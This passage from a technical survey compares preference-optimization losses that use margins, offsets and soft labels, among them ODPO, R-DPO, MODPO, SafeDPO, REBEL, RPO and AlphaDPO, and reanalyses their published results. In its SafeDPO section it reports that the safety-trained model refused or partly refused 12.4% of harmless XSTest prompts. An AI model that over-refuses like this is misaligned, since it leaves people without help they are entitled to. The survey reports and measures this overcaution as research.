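The first formula treats pairs one point apart as DPO does. The second gives a one-point difference a larger offset at the bottom of the scale than at the top. Neither formula produces a negative offset on whole-number ratings from 1 to 7, so this experiment, unlike the other two, only raised the weights.

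GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 100 test posts with summaries written by people. The models generated text at five temperatures, a setting that controls how random the output is. ODPO's average win rate was higher than DPO's at every temperature, and Amini and colleagues call the difference significant at temperatures 0 and 0.5. They also had GPT-4 compare the two methods' summaries directly:

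| Temperature | ODPO's win rate over DPO | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 41–61% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 40–60% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 52–71% |
| 0.75 | 48% | 38–58% |
| 1 | 57% | 47–66% |

With 100 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points. Only the result at temperature 0.5 is clearly above chance. If the two models were equally good, a single test would give a result at least that far from 50% about 2% of the time, and at least one of five independent tests would do so about 10% of the time. At temperature 0, where ODPO did significantly better against the human summaries, the direct comparison is practically a draw.

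Pooling the five temperatures gives 268 wins out of 500, or 53.6%. The interval would be 49% to 58% if all the comparisons were independent, but the true interval is wider because the same 100 posts appear at every temperature. Every temperature also uses the same trained models, so the results don't measure how much the win rate would vary between training runs. These results are compatible with no difference and with a useful advantage for ODPO. Amini and colleagues would have needed nearly 800 independent comparisons to reliably detect a true win rate of 55%.

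### Changing the shape and size of the offset

Amini and colleagues used the movie reviews again, with 5,000 pairs, to compare three offsets: the logarithm of the reward difference, the difference of the logarithms, and the plain difference. All three beat DPO. To reach a positive-sentiment score of about 0.8, the logarithm of the difference needed a KL divergence of about 0.4, the plain difference needed about 1, and the difference of the logarithms was in between.

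This ablation changes both the size of the offset and the relative weight of near-ties and clear preferences. For any positive g, the plain difference g exceeds log g by at least 1, so every pair gets a larger offset. As shown in the earlier comparison of losses, a larger margin weakens the regularization toward the reference model while gaps are small. The strength of that regularization is β · σ(−Δ), which is β/(1 + g) for Δ = log g. At g = 0.1, the strength is 0.91β with the logarithm and 0.48β with the plain difference. The plain difference also weights near-ties much more like clear preferences. A pair with g = 2 starts with 7.3 times the weight of a pair with g = 0.1 under the logarithm, but only 1.7 times under the plain difference. Either change could explain the extra divergence.

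The difference of the logarithms also has a weakness on these rewards, because it depends only on their ratio. Two clearly negative reviews with rewards of 0.02 and 0.002 get an offset of 2.3, the same as a positive review with a reward of 1.9 and a negative one with a reward of 0.19. The logarithm of the difference gives the two negative reviews an offset of −4.0.

A second ablation varied α from 0 to 1, with 7,500 pairs and β = 0.5. Larger values tended to give more positive reviews but more divergence from the initial model. On the Pareto front, the runs with the highest rewards had α = 1, and those with lower KL had smaller values. But in the averages for the same dataset size and β, ODPO had a lower KL than plain DPO (α = 0). The KL intervals are wide enough to allow both results, so it is uncertain whether the offset itself raises or lowers the divergence at a fixed β. It is also unclear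 which α is best. The example command for sentiment in rycolab's code sets α to 0.5 and β to 0.7, while the paper's main sentiment runs use α = 1.

### Noisy scores and missing baselines

Because the offset is computed from scores, a poorly scaled score can give more weight to a pair of continuations that barely differ than to a pair that differ a lot. The sentiment reward, for example, jumps by at least 1 when the classifier's label changes from negative to positive. Two continuations with positive probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 have rewards of 0.49 and 1.51, so the offset is about 0.02 and the starting weight is 0.50. Two others with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 have rewards of 1.51 and 1.99, so the offset is −0.73 and the starting weight is only 0.32.

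Human annotators may also use the rating scale differently. One may use all seven points and another only the middle of the scale, so the same strength of preference could appear as a gap of 6 or a gap of 2. With the logarithm of the difference, the offsets would be 1.79 and 0.69. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) similarly calls margins from ratings noisy and questions whether people can reliably give accurate scores. It proposes asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger and inferring the margins from their answers.

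Large scoring errors do the most damage. If an error reverses a pair and records a gap of 5, ODPO initially pushes the model toward the worse response with a weight of 0.83, compared with 0.5 in DPO. Such reversals are probably rarer than reversals of near-ties, whose weight ODPO reduces, so the net effect depends on how the errors are distributed. The logarithm limits the harm somewhat, because beyond a gap of 1 each extra point adds less to the offset.

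Amini and colleagues did not compare ODPO with DPO plus a tuned constant margin. Their closest comparison was with SLiC-HF, using a margin of 1, on the sentiment task. None of the SLiC-HF runs reached the Pareto front, but SLiC-HF also replaces the logistic loss with a hinge loss and measures the gap without a reference model, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of varying the offset with the score difference.

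The lack of a constant-margin baseline matters more for the summarization results than for the sentiment results. In the sentiment runs, a constant margin is unlikely to explain ODPO's lead, because early in training it acts much like a change in β, and the experiment covered a wide range of β for both methods. Dropping near-ties from the data is a more serious alternative, since training plain DPO only on pairs with opposite sentiments might give much of the same benefit without an offset. In the summarization runs, β was fixed and every offset was zero or positive, so a constant margin equal to the average offset could account for any gain. Shuffling the offsets among the pairs would test this directly, because it keeps their average but breaks the link between each offset and its pair.

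### Offsets for length, other objectives and safety

An offset doesn't have to measure how much better the winner is. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, use one to stop models from writing ever longer answers. They subtract α|y| from the reward in DPO's original objective, where |y| is the number of tokens and α is now a penalty per token. Solving for the reward as before leaves an extra +α|y| on each response, and the loss becomes

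loss = −log σ(u + α|y_w| − α|y_l|)

In the notation used here, R-DPO's offset is Δ = α(|y_l| − |y_w|). It is positive when the winner is shorter, so those pairs get more weight.

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on a dialogue dataset and on the Reddit summaries. In both datasets the preferred answers are only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues. Plain DPO nevertheless produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. Adding the offset with α = 0.01 kept the dialogue answers much closer in length to the initial model's. The offset averages about −0.04 on the dialogues, and a constant margin of that size would do almost nothing. The effect must therefore come from variation between pairs, where a length difference of 100 tokens moves the offset by 1. This is fairly clean evidence that an offset that varies between pairs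 can change a model in ways a constant margin cannot.

The length penalty had little effect on quality as GPT-4 judged it. Win rates against the datasets' preferred answers rose slightly on dialogues and fell slightly on summaries, and neither change was significant. At equal answer lengths, however, models with the penalty and a low β beat plain DPO at β = 0.5 by close to 20% on dialogues and 15% on summaries. Those models had also moved further from the reference model, so part of the advantage comes from the lower β. The penalty allowed a lower β without the long answers that usually come with it.

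Multi-objective DPO (MODPO) uses an offset to combine several goals, such as helpfulness and safety, when each preference dataset covers only one of them. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) starts from a weighted sum of the goals' rewards and derives the loss from the best model for that sum. With two goals, weights w₁ and w₂, and pairs labelled for the first goal, the loss is

loss = −log σ((u − w₂[r₂(x, y_w) − r₂(x, y_l)])/w₁)

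The second goal's reward, r₂, comes from a separate reward model trained beforehand on the other dataset. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and the winner in the example pair is the more helpful response. If the winner also scores 2 points higher on safety, the offset is +1 and the gradient weight is 0.73. If it scores 2 points lower, the offset is −1 and the gradient weight is only 0.05, so the model learns little from a response that is more helpful but less safe. In both cases, the gradient is also multiplied by 1/w₁.

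MODPO's offset has a firmer basis than ODPO's. In ODPO's sentiment and toxicity experiments, one score determined both the label and the offset. In MODPO, the offset contains information that the label lacks, and the objective determines its size, so there is no function f to choose. However, MODPO requires an extra reward model, which DPO was meant to avoid.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, work with binary safety labels. They first change the data. If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the two, and if both are unsafe, they discard the pair. They then add an offset for pairs in which one response is safe and the other is not:

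loss = −log σ(u − (b_l − b_w)Δ)

Here b is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and Δ is a constant. After the swaps every winner is safe, so the offset is Δ when the loser is unsafe and 0 when both responses are safe. Like the offsets in R-DPO and MODPO, it is a difference between two per-response numbers, so adding it is equivalent to tilting the reference model.

Kim and colleagues prove that the margin Δ leaves the best possible model unchanged. Their objective gives unsafe responses a reward of minus infinity, so the best reward gap between a safe and an unsafe response is already infinite, and a margin cannot change it. *BSO* (2026), a later paper on safety training, describes the margin as a heuristic that doesn't follow from the objective.

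Most of the improvement in harmlessness came from the swaps. Kim and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 pairs and tried Δ at 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The share of harmless responses was high at every value, including 0, and was about 97% in the main results, as judged by a separate scoring model. DPO with the same margin but no swaps did not reach that level. Raising Δ may have made little difference partly because the starting weight of a mixed pair is already 0.88 at Δ = 2 and 0.99 at Δ = 5, so larger values can only keep the weight high for longer. At Δ = 50 the model became less helpful, probably because mixed pairs kept almost their full weight while the pairs used to train helpfulness lost theirs.

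SafeDPO's safety also came with more refusals. On XSTest, a benchmark that includes 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, the SafeDPO model fully or partly refused 12.4% of these prompts, compared with 4% or less for every other method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to their objective's strict ban on unsafe responses.

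## Score gaps as regression targets and soft labels

ODPO uses a graded score as a threshold, so its loss keeps widening a gap that has already passed the offset. A score can instead set the value that the gap should reach. Let Δ = α[s(x, y_w) − s(x, y_l)], where α converts score points into units of u. The simplest loss of this kind is the squared distance

loss = (u − Δ)²

which is IPO's loss with a separate target for each pair. The other common form converts the score gap into a soft label, q = σ(Δ). This is the probability that a judge who followed the Bradley-Terry model with these scores would prefer the winner, and the model learns to predict it:

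loss = −q · log σ(u) − (1 − q) · log σ(−u)

The derivative of this loss with respect to u is σ(u) − q, which is zero only at u = Δ, so both losses have their minimum at the same gap. Plain DPO is the soft-label loss with q = 1.

With Δ = 1, the soft label is 0.731. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes towards a wider gap.

| u | ODPO, Δ = 1 | Squared, Δ = 1 | Soft label, q = 0.731 |
|---|---|---|---|
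| −1 | 0.881 | 4 | 0.462 |
| 0 | 0.731 | 2 | 0.231 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 1 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.269 | −2 | −0.150 |
| 4 | 0.047 | −6 | −0.251 |

At u = 1, ODPO gives the pair a weight of one half, while the gradients of the regression and soft-label losses are zero. Above u = 1, both of those losses narrow the gap, but the size of the soft-label gradient never exceeds 1 − q, which is 0.269 here.

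The two losses also average conflicting scores differently. Suppose one judge's scores give Δ = 0 and another's give Δ = 4. The squared loss is minimized at 2. The soft-label loss averages the probabilities 0.5 and 0.982 and is minimized at 1.05, so an extreme score has less influence.

### A model that matches every score gap

A model that reached all its targets would be proportional to π_ref · exp(αs/β), the exact solution of DPO's original objective with αs as the reward. The score counts once in this solution, whereas ODPO counts it twice when the labels already follow it. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove that the squared loss yields this solution if the training pairs cover every possible response. No real dataset covers them all, so the targets leave the model's probabilities for the remaining responses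 undetermined, as IPO's targets do.

Score differences are also additive. The difference between a and c equals the difference between a and b plus the difference between b and c, so a model can reach all its targets at once. IPO sets the same target for every pair, so its targets conflict when the data include all three pairs. Fisch and colleagues point out that this can make extra evidence shrink a gap. If the data contain only "a beats b" and "b beats c", IPO's optimal gap between a and c is twice the target. Adding a record in which a beats c lowers that gap to four thirds of the target, even though the record is further evidence for a over c.

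Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of both u and Δ and leaves either loss unchanged. The preference label is therefore redundant, because the sign of the score gap already shows which response is preferred. Developers can train on pairs without preference labels, as long as both responses have scores.

### Squared targets from a reward model

REBEL, short for "regression to relative reward based RL", applies the squared loss in rounds. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) mainly tests a version in which the current model generates two responses to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The model is then trained to fit the score difference, with its log-ratios measured against the model from the start of the round. The next round uses the updated model as its reference, so the target limits the gap only within a round. If every round fitted its targets exactly, the gap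 relative to the initial model would be three times the target after three rounds.

The most useful comparison in their experiments is with iterative DPO, which follows the same procedure but keeps only which response scored higher. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries on 600 posts:

| Model size | DPO | Iterative DPO | REBEL |
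|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 42.7% | 47.2% | 55.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 53.7% | 63.1% | 70.2% |

These win rates are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations of about 1.3 to 1.8 points. DPO used a fixed preference dataset, so its lower win rate partly reflects the data. The gap of seven or eight points between iterative DPO and REBEL is better evidence for graded targets. At 2.8 billion parameters, these two models also had similar KL divergences from the initial model (28.1 and 29.0), so weaker regularization is unlikely to explain the gap.

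The advantage was smaller when Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the best and worst of five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. DPO and the first round of REBEL used identical data. REBEL's length-controlled win rate was 48.3%, against 44.9% for DPO, but their uncorrected win rates were nearly equal (41.8% and 41.6%), as were their Arena-Hard scores (34.5 and 34.0). Two further rounds of REBEL on the same prompts added less than two points to the length-controlled win rate and lowered the Arena-Hard score to 30.0, and Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting.

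Fisch and colleagues kept the data fixed and tested whether matching a reward model, which they call distillation, protects against biased preferences. They used one reward model to relabel pairs of Reddit summaries and later to evaluate the results. From these pairs they drew training sets of 30,000, varying how often the longer summary was preferred from 20% to 80% across sets. They trained a second reward model on each biased set to produce the targets.

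Distillation outperformed both DPO and IPO when the longer summary was preferred in half the pairs or fewer, and when it was preferred in more than 60%. The second reward model was trained only on pairs that DPO also used, so its scores added no new judgments. The gain probably came from replacing apparently certain labels with finite, smoothed ones.

Fisch and colleagues also trained five reward models with different length biases. Their loss fitted the policy to whichever reward model it was already closest to, with an extra penalty for moving away from the reference model. This ensemble did especially well when the training data usually preferred shorter summaries, but its design relied on knowing in advance that length was the problem. On ordinary helpfulness dialogues, with no bias added, the version with a single reward model and DPO each won 48.2% of their direct comparisons.

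### Soft labels from ratings

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) applied the soft-label loss to ratings in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*. They computed the score gaps from GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback and from net votes on Reddit responses, and tuned α on held-out pairs. GPT-4 graded the trained models on MT-Bench.

| Model | Data | DPO | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 6.09 | 6.10 |
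| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback | 7.41 | 7.58 |
| Gemma 2B | Reddit votes | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B | Reddit votes | 6.49 | 7.23 |

Gemma 7B trained with IPO on UltraFeedback scored 6.50, below its score of 6.84 before preference training. Training with a soft label of 0.9 or 0.8 for every pair gave a score of 7.12, so softening all the labels equally did not help.

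The differences on UltraFeedback are too small to mean much. When Kim and colleagues removed the 6% of pairs with equal ratings and trained Gemma 7B with plain DPO, its score fell from 7.40 to 6.93. A model should learn little from tied pairs, so the drop suggests that scores vary considerably between runs. Only the 0.74-point gain from Reddit votes with Gemma 7B is clearly larger than that drop. Votes are noisy, and many of the Reddit pairs have small gaps, where soft labels differ most from DPO's labels.

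In the third pass over UltraFeedback, DPO's implicit reward gaps on held-out pairs rose sharply and its MT-Bench score fell. With soft labels, the gaps stayed moderate and the score improved, although it had been lower than DPO's after the first pass. The soft-label model's implied preference probabilities were also better calibrated, meaning closer to how often the winner was preferred.

### One framework for several losses

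*Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (NVIDIA, 2024) introduced reward-aware preference optimization (RPO) to stop DPO from overfitting, by making the implicit reward gap approximate a reward model's score gap. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generalizes RPO by allowing different measures of the distance between the two gaps. With squared distance, RPO's loss is the distillation loss. With the KL divergence between σ(Δ) and σ(u), it differs from the soft-label loss only by a constant, so it has the same gradient as Margin Matching Preference Optimization.

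Other methods correspond to particular score gaps. DPO is the soft-label version with an infinite gap for every pair, and a constant soft label of 0.9 corresponds to a gap of 2.2. IPO is the squared-error version with a constant gap.

SimPO fits the framework less well. Sun and colleagues include it only with γ = 0, so the framework does not cover SimPO's margin. They also require a reference whose log-probability is proportional to length, which they acknowledge is not a valid probability distribution. Even then the match is loose, because such a reference subtracts a multiple of the length from the log-probability, while SimPO divides by the length.

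The experiments are an unusually favourable test of graded scores, because the same reward model scored the training pairs and evaluated the trained models. The table gives win rates over the initial model on AlpacaEval prompts.

| Loss | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.6% | 82.2% |
| SimPO | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| Soft labels | 72.8% | 80.9% |
| Squared | 62.8% | 73.7% |

Soft labels did no better than DPO here, even with scores that were correct by definition. Part of the reason may be that each pair matched the best of several responses with a random one, so the winner was often clearly better. The tuning range also matters. Sun and colleagues tried scale factors from 1 to 100, and at 100 a reward gap of only 0.1 gives a soft label of 0.99995, so their best soft-label run could have been close to plain DPO.

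The squared loss's poor result is hard to reconcile with REBEL's success, although REBEL's largest gains came from responses that the model wrote during training. When Sun and colleagues also generated responses during training, the squared loss improved to 74.8% and 76.1%, but soft labels reached 77.9% and 85.5%. Several squared-loss runs crashed.

In a more recent comparison, offsets did better than targets overall. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. On average, a DPO loss with the rating gap as an offset outperformed distillation, RPO, DPO, IPO and SimPO. RPO did best in one of the six tests, Llama 3.1 on AlpacaEval, but Viano and colleagues describe it as difficult to tune.

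The second-ranked loss adds the squared rating term, (u − Δ)²/(2V), to plain DPO. With the chosen V = 0.01, the combined minimum lies at most 0.01 above Δ, so this loss is almost the same as distillation. It nevertheless beat distillation, for which the learning rate had been lowered from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷. Much of the difference between the two may therefore come from optimization settings, which makes the rest of the ranking less certain as well.

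### Use in released models

Three rounds of RPO produced the final Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct. NVIDIA also used RPO for its Llama-Nemotron reasoning models. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports that two rounds, with the model generating responses during training, raised one model's Arena-Hard score from 69.1 to 88.1.

The target had no practical effect with the settings in that run. With a reward scale of 3 and β = 0.00001, a reward gap of 1 sets a target of u = 3, which requires h to reach 300,000. Realistic changes in log-probabilities are far smaller, so u stays near 0 and each pair keeps a nearly constant push of q − 0.5, which is 0.45 for a reward gap of 1 and 0.07 for a gap of 0.1. The scores determined how much each pair counted, while the learning rate and the number of steps determined how far the model moved.

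NVIDIA's later models instead use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the rewards of a group of responses to the same prompt (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025; *NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, 2025).

The Chinese company Moonshot AI still uses squared-error targets to train its Kimi models. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 Kimi methods as fitting each response's log-ratio to its reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward for the prompt. The baseline removes the normalizing term Z(x), as the second response does in a pair.

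Huang and colleagues prove, for simplified models with fixed features, that training with these losses or a version of REBEL is efficient when the initial model already produces good responses fairly often. Their proof depends on resetting the reference model regularly, so it does not cover training on one fixed set of pairs.

### When the scores are wrong or badly scaled

A target limits how far the gap can grow, but the limit is useful only if the scores have a sensible scale. The table applies three values of α to the news-summary pair (score gap 0.5) and the cleaning-product pair (score gap 8). The targets for h assume β = 0.1.

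| α | Summary pair: soft label | Summary pair: target h | Cleaning pair: soft label | Cleaning pair: target h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.512 | 0.5 | 0.690 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.622 | 5 | 0.9997 | 80 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 50 | 1.000 | 800 |

When the scores are too small, every target is close to zero and the model barely changes from the reference model. Training then treats even the dangerous cleaning advice as not much worse than the other response.

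When the score gaps are too large, the soft labels all approach 1 and the loss turns back into plain DPO. The squared loss doesn't cap its targets. Its gradient at the start of training is proportional to the score gap, so the cleaning pair gets 16 times the weight of the summary pair at any α, and a few extreme scores can dominate an update. For the squared loss, multiplying all scores by ten is equivalent to dividing β by ten, apart from the overall size of the loss. Tuning β can therefore correct the overall scale of the scores, but not uneven spacing, such as when a one-point difference means more at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

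Saturated scores are a separate problem. If a scorer gives two excellent responses 10 out of 10, both losses pull the gap toward a target of zero, even if people reliably prefer one response. Plain DPO would still learn from the preference label. So would an ODPO-style loss that uses the plain score difference as its offset, because the offset is zero for such a pair and the loss reduces to plain DPO.

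Errors in the direction of the score gap do more harm. Suppose a scorer records a gap of 5 in favour of the worse response. The soft-label loss has an initial gradient of magnitude 0.49 towards that response, about the same as DPO with a wrong label, and the gradient reaches zero when u favours the worse response by 5. The squared loss has an initial gradient of magnitude 10 in the same direction.

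A separate human label gives an offset loss some protection against wrong scores. If the label is right and the score gap is −5, the pair's starting weight falls to 0.007, so the pair has little effect on training and the model does not learn the error. Viano and colleagues tested this by swapping the ratings on up to 30% of pairs while keeping the labels. Their offset loss was almost unaffected when the offset equalled the rating gap, but its performance deteriorated quickly when they multiplied the gap by four.

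A learned scorer can also become less reliable as training changes the model's responses. Sun and colleagues trained a new reward model on their preference pairs and used it to score responses generated during training. On AlpacaEval prompts, the resulting soft-label models won only 58.5% (8B) and 52.2% (70B) of comparisons with the initial models, far fewer than models trained with DPO directly on the same pairs. The learned reward kept rising during training while the true reward fell.

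## Margins computed from the model or a reward model

ODPO and the regression losses need a score for every response, but many preference datasets record only which response won. Without such scores, several methods compute a margin for each pair from the trained model's probabilities or from a reward model trained on the same labels. The methods differ in which pairs get larger margins. AlphaDPO and γ-PO raise the margin where the model already separates the two responses well, on the assumption that those preferences are the clearest. AMaPO and MADPO strengthen the training signal for pairs that the model ranks poorly or that a reward model scores as nearly equal.

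### Larger margins where the gap is already wide

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaDPO*, keep SimPO's gap u, which uses average log-probabilities, but replace the fixed γ with

m = γ + α · M*

M is DPO's implicit reward gap, βh. M* is M minus its mean over the training data, divided by its standard deviation, so a pair one standard deviation above the mean has a margin of γ + α. The margin changes with the model, but each gradient update treats it as a constant. AlphaDPO adds one hyperparameter, α, which was 0.05 or 0.2 in the main experiments.

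With α = 0, the loss is SimPO's. Wu and colleagues also state that α = 1 corresponds to DPO, but their own formula contradicts this. Before normalization and length averaging, the quantity inside the logistic function is

(1 − α) · β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_θ(y_l|x)) + α · β log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − γ

When α = 1, the trained model's term is zero, so each pair's gradient weight would stay constant throughout training. The reference term also has the opposite sign from the one in DPO.

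The fixed part of the margin, γ, still matters. On Llama-3-Instruct with the newer preference labels, AlphaDPO had a length-controlled win rate of 58.7%, which fell to 55.6% without the adaptive part and 51.2% without γ. On Mistral-Instruct, the win rate fell from 32.3% to 30.2% without the adaptive part and 31.9% without γ. Two other versions built the adaptive part from the reference model's probabilities alone or from their inverse. They shift the margins in opposite directions, yet both scored 56.3% on Llama, which makes small gains from any one formula hard to interpret.

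Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, introduce γ-PO, which can modify either DPO or SimPO. Before each update, it collects 256 current and recent gaps u_i and chooses margins γ_i that minimize

average of [−log σ(u_i − γ_i)] + τ · KL(p ‖ uniform), where p_i = γ_i / Σγ_j

The margins must average a preset value γ₀, so the method redistributes a fixed total. Raising a pair's margin increases its loss at a rate of σ(γ_i − u_i). That rate is lowest for pairs with wide gaps, so those pairs get larger margins. The KL term keeps the margins close to equal, and its strength τ is the only new hyperparameter. The algorithm solves for the margins in a separate step before updating the model, but the paper does not state whether the algorithm blocks gradients through them.

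In practice, the redistribution is tiny. At the minimum, the margins of two pairs satisfy

γ_i/γ_j = exp((γ₀/τ) · [σ(γ_j − u_j) − σ(γ_i − u_i)])

The bracket is always below 1, so the largest margin is less than e^(γ₀/τ) times the smallest. With the published settings, the largest margin exceeds the smallest by at most 1.5% on Mistral, 2.5% on Gemma 2, 4% on Llama 3 and 10.5% on Qwen2.5. On Llama 3, where γ₀ is 0.4, all the margins lie within about 0.016 of one another, which can change a gradient weight by at most 0.004. If the code follows the formulas, γ-PO applied to SimPO is almost exactly SimPO with γ = γ₀. Sun and colleagues note that most margins end up near γ₀.

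### Larger margins for pairs below the batch average

Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, argue that a fixed margin wastes updates on pairs the model already ranks correctly, while DPO's built-in margin can leave wrongly ranked pairs with too little gradient. Their method also starts from SimPO's loss. It compares each pair's gap u with the mean μ and standard deviation s of the gaps in the current batch:

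e = max(μ · (μ − u)/s, 0)

m = β · exp(e) if e > 0, and m = 0 otherwise

No gradient flows through m. AMaPO adds no hyperparameters and removes γ, so only β and the learning rate need tuning.

The margin jumps from 0 to at least β when a pair's gap falls below the batch mean. This requires a gap of at least 1 in average log-probability, more than in any of Meng and colleagues' SimPO setups. Suppose β = 3, as in the Llama experiments, and the batch has a mean gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A pair with u = 1.9 then has a margin of 3.7 and a weight of 0.85, while a pair with u = 2.1 has no margin and a weight of 0.11, even though the model ranks both pairs correctly and by nearly the same gap.

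The formula also reverses when the batch mean is negative, giving the margin to pairs above the mean and none to the worst-ranked pairs. This probably happens often at the start of training, because Fan and colleagues found that the initial gaps in SimPO's datasets centre on zero. The problem should disappear once training makes the average gap positive.

### Amplifying near-ties with a reward model

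Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, takes the measure of difficulty from outside the trained model. The method, MADPO, first trains a reward model on the preference pairs and then freezes it. Let d be the reward model's score for the recorded winner minus its score for the loser. MADPO multiplies the plain DPO loss by a weight:

loss = −w · log σ(u), where w = σ(c · d)/σ(d)

The coefficient c is close to a maximum, c_max, when the two scores are nearly equal. It falls to 1 when the size of d reaches a threshold τ, and approaches a minimum, c_min, beyond that. A parameter λ sets how sharply it falls. When d is −τ or lower, w is 1. MADPO therefore adds four hyperparameters as well as a reward model. Since w depends only on the frozen reward model, it stays the same throughout training and no gradient flows through it.

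MADPO multiplies each pair's loss by a weight w and subtracts nothing from u. If a pair is labelled only once, w makes its updates stronger or weaker, but the loss still has no finite minimum. The loss has a finite target for the gap only when judges disagree about the pair. For example, suppose the reward model scores the two news summaries 0.5 apart (d = 0.5) and c is 4. If the judges follow the reward model, 62% of them prefer the higher-scored summary. Labels in its favour have a weight of 1.42 and labels against it have a weight of 0.32, so the weighted vote is 88% to 12%. The loss is then lowest at a gap of 2, which equals c · d, compared with 0.5 in plain DPO.

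The reduction for easy pairs is much weaker than the name c_min suggests. Rho proves that the best gap is c · d, but the proof assumes that the weight formula applies to both possible labels. Beyond the threshold, a label that contradicts the reward model has a weight of 1, and the best gap becomes log[σ(c · d)/σ(−d)]. If the two answers about cleaning products score 8 points apart and τ is 7, plain DPO's best gap is 8 and MADPO's is at least 7.3, even if c is 0.

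The experimental results are consistent with this. Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 97,712 human-labelled pairs of Reddit summaries, and Gemini 3 Flash judged the outputs on 1,000 held-out posts. The judge compared each pair of outputs in both orders, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. MADPO's wins exceeded its losses by 31 to 35 percentage points against DPO, depending on the sampling temperature, and by 65 to 68 points against IPO. Its lead over β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch, was only 2 to 11 points. Rho did not compare MADPO with SimPO.

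| Version | Wins minus losses against the initial model |
|---|---|
| DPO | 42.0 to 44.9 points |
| MADPO, reduced weight on easy pairs only | 48.3 to 52.4 points |
| MADPO, amplified near-ties only | 80.0 to 83.0 points |

The full method beat the amplification-only version by 5.2 points when the models always chose the most likely token, and the two roughly tied at higher temperatures.

Amplifying near-ties may help for reasons other than their difficulty. A coefficient of 4 gives near-ties the same best model as DPO with β divided by 4. Rho tuned β over 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for every method, so MADPO could reach effective β values not tested for DPO. The weights also suppress labels that mildly contradict the reward model, which may remove annotation errors. Training plain DPO with a lower β, or only on pairs where the reward model agrees with the label, would help separate these explanations.

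### Opposite margins for the same two pairs

The disagreement is easiest to see with AlphaDPO and AMaPO, which both use the trained model's own probabilities. Suppose partway through training the cleaning-product pair has a gap of u = 1 and the news-summary pair has a gap of u = 0. The mean gap and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the cleaning-product pair is one standard deviation above the mean and the news-summary pair is one below. Assume the same is true of their values of AlphaDPO's M*. The table uses the two papers' settings for Llama-3-Instruct (γ = 0.6 and α = 0.2 for AlphaDPO, β = 3 for AMaPO), with a fixed margin of 0.6 for comparison.

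| Rule | Margin, cleaning pair | Margin, summary pair | Weight, cleaning pair | Weight, summary pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| AlphaDPO | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| AMaPO | 0 | 4.9 | 0.27 | 0.99 |

AlphaDPO gives the clear pair twice the margin of the near-tie, while AMaPO gives the clear pair no margin. The near-tie still has the larger gradient weight under both rules, but AlphaDPO narrows the difference and AMaPO widens it to almost four to one. With γ-PO's Llama settings, its margins for the same two gaps would differ by about 1%.

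A simplified rule shows what these choices do to training. Let the margin be m = γ + k(u − μ), where k is positive if wider gaps get larger margins and negative if they get smaller ones. The gradient weight is then

σ(m − u) = σ(γ − kμ − (1 − k)u)

A positive k makes the weight fall more slowly as the gap widens, much as a lower β would, and a negative k makes it fall faster, as a higher β would. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about how steeply the weight should fall, which β already controls. The published settings partly support this reading. AMaPO, which makes the weight fall faster, uses a β of 2 or 3, while AlphaDPO, which makes it fall more slowly, uses 10 in two of its four setups and 2.5 in the other two.

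The model's gap is also an unreliable sign of how strong a preference is. If the initial model strongly favours the dangerous cleaning advice, the pair has a negative gap under SimPO's measure, and γ-PO gives it a below-average margin. ODPO would give the same pair a large offset, because the two responses' external scores are far apart. γ-PO and AlphaDPO treat a pair as clear when the model already separates the responses, which it can do for near-ties and fail to do when one response is obviously better.

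### Results against SimPO and DPO

All three methods based on the model's own gaps beat both baselines on AlpacaEval 2 in their own papers. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

| Method tested | Model | DPO | SimPO | Method tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDPO | Llama-3-Instruct | 40.2% | 43.8% | 46.6% |
| AlphaDPO | Llama-3-Instruct, new labels | 51.9% | 55.6% | 58.7% |
| AlphaDPO | Mistral-Instruct | 20.3% | 30.2% | 32.3% |
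| AlphaDPO | Gemma 2 9B | 70.4% | 72.4% | 73.4% |
| γ-PO on SimPO | Llama-3-Instruct, new labels | 46.8% | 54.3% | 55.4% |
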